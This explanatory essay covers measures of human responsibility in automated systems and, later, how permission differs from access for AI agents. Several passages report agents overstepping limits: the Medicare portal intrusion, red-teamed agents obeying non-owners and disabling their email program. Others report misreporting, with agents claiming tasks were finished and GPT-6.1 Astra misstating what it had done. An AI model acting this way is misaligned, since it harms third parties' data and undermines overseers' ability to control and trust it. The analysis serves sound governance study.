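*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a real job in an Israeli cheese factory, where the gap was wider. When an alert indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor in one of the 30 containers gives a false alert, so alerts are right 99.975% of the time. The operators thought that in about 90% of cases they could tell from memory whether the container was empty.

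Even when the operator suspects that the container still has milk in it, the alert is right with a probability of about 99.8%. Going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty, and flushing a container with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for going to look and about 11 shekels for flushing. The best policy is always to flush, so the operator's share is zero.

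Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the factory about an operator who had followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the man had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker thought he had full or nearly full responsibility. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how managers in general think.

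The supervisor had a better argument than the calculation suggests. In the story, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one usually lasts four hours. An alert so soon after filling is much more suspicious than an average alert. The operator could also have asked the supervisor, which would have taken much less time than the 15-minute trip to the container, the only alternative in the model.

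### One event

In 2011, unauthorised trading by one employee cost the Swiss bank UBS more than $2 billion. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people who ignore a warning that turns out to be right should always have to resign, given that such systems also produce many false alarms.

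The entropy formula can't measure the human's contribution to a single event, because one event gives no probabilities from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer therefore offer two other measures for cases where the human made the final choice. If the machine acted entirely alone, as in automatic emergency braking, they set the human's contribution to zero.

One measure is the human's share of the information. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A doctor's examination alone would lower the chance to 20%, and a program's result alone would raise it to 90%. Combining the two correctly gives about 69%, which is closer to the program's 90% than to the doctor's 20%, so the doctor's share is below one half. The measure assumes that she combines the evidence perfectly, and an investigator would have to reconstruct what she knew at the time.

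The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew. It compares the expected value U of her choice with that of the best available choice:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) ÷ e^U(best)

The best choice scores 1, and a choice worse by one unit of value scores about 0.37. But the score depends on the units. With units a tenth of the size, the same choice would score less than 0.0001, so anyone using the measure in a disciplinary hearing would first have to justify the units.

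An older measure for single events is based on the number of other things, N, that would have had to change before a person's action made a difference. The person's causal responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1). Suppose a weapon can't fire without an operator's approval, and she approves every request without looking. If she had refused this one, the weapon wouldn't have fired, so N is 0 and her causal responsibility is 1. The entropy formula gives her a share of zero. Both figures are correct, because she could have stopped the strike but had no effect on which targets the weapon attacked.

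Neither approach suits two cars that continuously adjust to each other. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure for such cases, based on how far one agent's behaviour reduces the actions open to another.

### What the number can't distinguish

The human who reverses one recommendation in ten at random has a share of 47%. Suppose the machine is wrong one time in ten, equally often for A and for B. A second human who reverses exactly the wrong recommendations also has a share of 47%. The second human raises the proportion of correct decisions from 90% to 100%, while the first lowers it to 82%.

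The same thing happened in the experiment with pairs. The error rates in the 2020 paper imply that students went against the strong machine about 15% of the time, when a perfectly rational student would have done so less than 2% of the time. They got about 81% of the items right, while the machine alone would have got 87%, so their 49% share of the outcome came largely from interfering with the machine.

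An operator's share can be low even when her contribution is valuable, because the formula doesn't weight decisions by how much they matter. If she reverses one recommendation in 10,000, her share is about 0.15%, even if that reversal prevents a plane crash.

Designers can still use the share to check whether a reviewer has any effect. If a reviewer approves every recommendation for a year, her share is zero, and her employer should find out whether she would notice a bad one. But a high share is no evidence that a reviewer is doing the job well, because reviewers who decided at random could also meet a minimum share set by a regulator.

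The engineering students who sorted rectangles also got immediate feedback on every answer, which few people who supervise machines get. Douer, Meyer and their colleagues ran all of these tests, so the model still needs testing by other researchers and in more realistic work.

### A causal share is not a share of blame

If a doctor's causal share is 12% and a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, it doesn't follow that she deserves 12% of the blame. Equating the two is the sixth common confusion, and it is easy to make because "responsible" can refer to either causal contribution or blame.

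The formula uses only the probabilities of what the machine and the human do. Blame also depends on the human's duties, what she knew or should have known, and what else she could have done. Someone who approves every recommendation has a share of zero whether she does so after checking each one and finding it sound or while watching television, although she neglects her duty only in the second case.

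Two formal accounts of blame consider more than causation. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) combines a causal model with a description of the agent's beliefs. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) bases blameworthiness on what each party could know and the cost of making a decision. People's ordinary judgements also seem to depend on more than causation. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine.

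Douer and colleagues come close to the confusion themselves. They compare the cheese-factory operator's share of zero with his managers' ratings of how responsible he was for the loss, and treat the difference as a bias. But the managers may have been thinking about his duty to ask the supervisor. If the operator was innocent, it was because flushing was the sensible choice given what he knew. His share would also have been zero if he had followed the alerts out of laziness when they were wrong half the time.

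Treating the share as blame would also reward manufacturers for selling less accurate machines, because doing so could shift most of the blame to the user. In the hard task, replacing the strong machine with the weak one raised the human's predicted share from 12% to 69%.

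## AI agents that can do more than they are permitted to do

The machine in the inspection experiments could only show a red or green light, and a student made every decision. An AI agent can place an order, send an email or delete a file itself, so someone has to decide before it starts what it is permitted to do.

### What an agent receives

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to find a cheaper supplier of printer paper and order 50 boxes. The agent works with four things:

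- *An instruction*, which is the text of her request plus any standing instructions.
- *Credentials*, the digital keys that let it into the company's email and purchasing accounts.
- *Tools*, the programs it can run, such as a web browser.
- *Limits*, such as a maximum of €500 and a ban on opening personnel files.

A limit is *enforced* if something outside the agent stops the agent from exceeding it, as when the purchasing account rejects any order above €500. It is *stated* if it exists only as text in the instructions. An agent may nearly always follow a stated limit, but nothing prevents a violation if the agent misreads the text or if a forbidden step would finish the job. Enforced limits can also have gaps. If the account checks each order separately, the agent can spend €1,200 by placing three orders of €400.

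Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks and asked twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own email account and virtual computer. The virtual computer enforced a limit by keeping the agent away from the researchers' personal files. Inside it, the agent could run commands freely and edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Any rule in those instructions was therefore a very weak limit, because the agent could rewrite it.

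The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and sometimes reported a task as finished when it wasn't. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who configures it and can change its permissions, from the provider of the underlying model and from non-owners, who can talk to the agent but have no authority over it. They warn that a person's display name doesn't prove which of these roles she has. The participants were trying to cause failures, and some of their attempts didn't work. Because the failures were provoked, the eleven cases show that such failures happen, but not how often they would happen in an ordinary office.

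### Two meanings of "authorization"

In computer security, "authorisation" can mean either permission from a person or organisation or a program's decision to allow a request. Suppose a payroll clerk's login opens every salary record, but her manager has asked her to correct only one. If she opens a different one, the computer authorises the request although nobody gave her permission to look. "Control authority" in flight engineering is similarly ambiguous.

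Permission is authority. Ability consists of skill and resources, and access is one of those resources. A skilled agent may reach things that nobody meant to give it access to.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' permissions, points out that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do but easier to constrain which resources it can reach. This gives engineers a practical reason to concentrate on access, but access rules usually apply to files and accounts, not to purposes. A credential that lets an agent read customers' addresses to send invoices also lets it read them to compile a marketing list.

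Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task requires. The rule that authority should not exceed ability does not provide this protection, because an agent with access to everything satisfies it. Organisations often apply least privilege less strictly to people. A cleaner may carry the keys to every office, because she knows which drawers to leave alone and would lose her job for opening them. The threat of dismissal does not restrain an agent in this way, and removing one of its credentials is usually easy.

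### Delegation, step by step

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Agents often use the principal's login, so a website can't tell the agent from the principal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as impersonation and recommends credentials that name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) requires that a third party be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for what it is about to do.

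In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice owns an agent and permits it to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Suppose also that she invests for a family trust, the permission runs from Monday to Friday, and she tells the agent to buy only government bonds. The agent passes part of the work to a second agent that specialises in bonds.

1. *Alice hands over authority.* She issues a credential that names her, the agent, the amount and the dates. Her broker can enforce all of these. "Only government bonds" is a stated limit, because it appears only in her instruction.
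2. *Her agent passes some of it on.* It may do so only if Alice allows it. *Overlaying Governance* includes delegation with a maximum depth, so she could allow a second agent but not a third. Her agent can't give away more authority than it has. It permits the second agent to spend $20,000 by Wednesday.
3. *The amounts have to add up.* If the first agent can still spend $50,000, the two can spend $70,000 between them, even though each stays within its own credential. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking permissions, prevents this by reserving each amount against a total before the transaction goes ahead. Checking and reserving have to be a single step. Otherwise, with $15,000 left, both agents might check at the same moment and each find room for a $10,000 trade.
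4. *Alice changes her mind.* On Tuesday she revokes the first agent's permission, and with it any permission that agent passed on. If the broker checks a current record before every trade, as in *Provable Authority*, it can stop both agents. If the second agent instead holds a credential that works until Wednesday, it can keep trading after its permission has ended. Revoking the permission doesn't undo the trades the agents have already made.
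5. *Alice keeps her duties.* The trust's beneficiaries can still ask her where the money went.

Suppose the first agent leaves out "only government bonds" when it instructs the second, which buys $8,000 of bonds in a failing airline. Every credential is valid and the second agent has followed its instructions, but Alice did not permit the purchase. She could have prevented it by listing the permitted bonds in the credential, so that the broker would enforce the limit.

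*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. That makes sense if the delegate is a person or a company, but a program can't be blamed or made to pay, so a complete transfer to one would leave nobody with the duty. *Overlaying Governance* models delegation on contract law, where it means transferring a contractual duty, but the party that delegates usually remains liable if the delegate fails. When Alice delegates to an agent, she hands over the work and some authority, and she gains duties such as choosing a suitable agent, limiting its access and checking the results.

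Ferreira distinguishes the power to revoke permission from the power to stop the program. Different parties may hold these powers. If Alice rents her agent from a vendor, she can withdraw its permission but may have to ask the vendor to shut it down. Ferreira also distinguishes whoever assigns a subtask from the ultimate principal. The first agent gave the second its task, but Alice is the principal of both.

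### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute, it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later.

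On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he blamed the delay on the company wanting to understand more of the facts first. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which let it notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours.

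The Australian government announced on 10 November that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties and to make reporting of AI breaches mandatory, with legislation due in 2027. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies have until now decided whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

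OpenAI maintains that the breach was unintentional, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). Intent affects how much blame the company deserves, but not whether the agent had permission. A principal can delegate only authority that it has, and OpenAI had none over the Australian government's files, so the agent would have lacked permission even if OpenAI had ordered it to open them.

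### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

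The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles.

Suppose an agent meets 200 obstacles a day, and its user would let it work around 190 of them but not the other 10. If the agent always asks and each answer takes her three minutes, she spends ten hours a day answering. If it never asks, it exceeds its authority 10 times a day. Asking every time is worthwhile if the average breach does more harm than the loss of an hour of her time, provided she answers correctly. An agent that asked only about the 10 she would refuse would take up half an hour of her day, but it would have to recognise them. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably recognise when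 to defer to their owners.

OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Enforcing this limit is sensible during training, but many customers want an agent that can use the internet, so they still depend partly on the agent keeping to its stated limits.

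The table sorts both cases by the six concepts.

| Concept | Medicare files | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent could reach the files; OpenAI could restrict and monitor the agent | The model could finish harder tasks than before |
| Authority | Nobody entitled to do so had permitted the agent to open them | The model went beyond what testers had authorised |
| Control | The agent steered its own search; OpenAI learned of the breach too late to stop it | OpenAI controlled whether the public got the model |
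| Autonomy | OpenAI set the task; the agent selected the method | The model sometimes carried on without asking |
| Responsibility | OpenAI: contain the agent and give prompt notice. Services Australia: secure the portal | OpenAI: test the model and act on the results |
| Accountability | OpenAI answered to parliament; no criminal investigation | OpenAI explained its decision to journalists |

OpenAI had much more control in the second case because it found the problem while it could still prevent the harm, whereas it discovered the Medicare breach more than seven weeks after it happened.

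### User, owner, deployer or developer?

Several parties may share responsibility for what an agent does. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service, an owner keeps the agent running and can stop it, and a user gives it a task. These roles usually belong to different parties, but OpenAI filled all of them in the Medicare case, so there was little room to dispute who was responsible.

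Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places responsibility downstream, with whoever accepts something from someone else. His premise is that nobody can make promises on another's behalf. An agent doesn't have to act on a language model's recommendation, so the agent is responsible if it does. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it, and the end user has "final responsibility" for using the service at all. In his view, users who accept the terms and conditions take on responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs.

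This stops a company from blaming its model supplier for a bad recommendation that the company's own agent didn't have to follow. But being free to refuse something is of little use to a person who can't tell that it is dangerous, and a user learns hardly anything about an agent by clicking through twenty pages of terms.

Burgess's downstream principle would also, awkwardly, make the Australian portal responsible for letting the agent in in the Medicare case, because he holds a tool responsible for allowing access when an agent requests it. He would not excuse OpenAI, because he also wants the agent's side to clean up any harm to third parties, and he accepts that negligent policies can shift the blame. These two additions are more convincing than the principle itself.

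Ferreira holds the principal answerable while a mandate is in force, and the owner when there isn't one. This works well when the agent does what the principal asked, but is less helpful when the agent exceeds its mandate, since a customer may have set a clear limit that only the vendor could enforce.

One option the Australian review raised is a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers. A company would commit it if its AI model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The prosecution would not have to show that anyone ordered the harm. Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence is only a suggestion so far, and its reach would depend largely on which steps a court considered reasonable.

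No single ranking of the four roles will suit every case, because blame should depend on which limit failed and who could have set or enforced a better one. Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to move some appointments, and it also opens patients' billing records. If the clinic gave the agent an administrator's login for convenience, the clinic is at fault. If the vendor's instructions required that login, the vendor is also at fault. The developer shares the blame if its tests had shown that the model often exceeds its scope and it sold the model without a warning. The receptionist is to blame only if she asked for the records or ignored signs that the agent was reading them.

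### Workers who didn't set the limits

The receptionist may still have to explain the incident to an angry patient. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked with AI systems in healthcare, finance or management, often under arrangements others had made. The workers' influence over a decision depended on the system's role.

- As an *assistant*, the system advised doctors, who made the final decision and answered for it.
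- As an *arbiter*, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers.
- As a *manager*, it assigned shifts or recommended choices that everyone expected workers to follow.

A banker described the second arrangement: "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Bank staff told interviewers about customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The staff thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. They wanted to know what had led to a refusal and what the customer could change.

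Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*: workers remain accountable for decisions that the system now has the authority to make. It resembles the double bind, but some of the bank staff had even less choice than Woods's operator, who could reject the machine's answer. In the manager role, workers could often depart from the recommendation, but they had to justify it when they did. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

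Letting everyone override the system isn't always the best solution. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. When a system assigns people's work, a way to challenge its rules together may be more useful to them than individual overrides. One restaurant worker, for example, wanted to know why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar.

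The sample is small, and each role came from a single field, so some of the differences between roles may be due to the field. Many of the systems were underwriting or scheduling programs, unlike the tool-using agents in the Medicare and Astra cases. But the problem doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is. Lee and colleagues want organisations to decide before deployment where the AI will fit in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its outputs, and what those people will need. They add that someone must also ask who has the authority to make these decisions.

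### Access taken for permission

Inferring permission from access is the seventh common confusion. After an agent has opened a file it should have left alone, someone might defend it like this:

1. The computer authorised the agent's request.
2. An agent may do whatever it has authorization to do.
3. Therefore the agent was allowed to open the file.

In the first premise, "authorised" means that a program let the request through, but in the second, "authorization" has to mean that somebody entitled to give permission gave it. The payroll clerk could use the same argument to justify reading the director's salary.

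Access can be *evidence* of permission. A shopkeeper who leaves the door open at noon is inviting people in, and anyone who publishes a web page expects strangers to read it. The evidence is strong if the owner deliberately matched access to permission, and weak if the access is due to a mistake or to the visitor's skill. If Services Australia left a weakness in its portal, it may have neglected its duty, but that did not give anyone permission to enter.

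An agent can keep its access after it loses its permission. Suppose an office manager tells her agent on Friday to stop using the purchasing account but doesn't cancel its credential. If the agent's scheduled task to reorder paper runs on Monday without her new instruction, the account will still accept the order.
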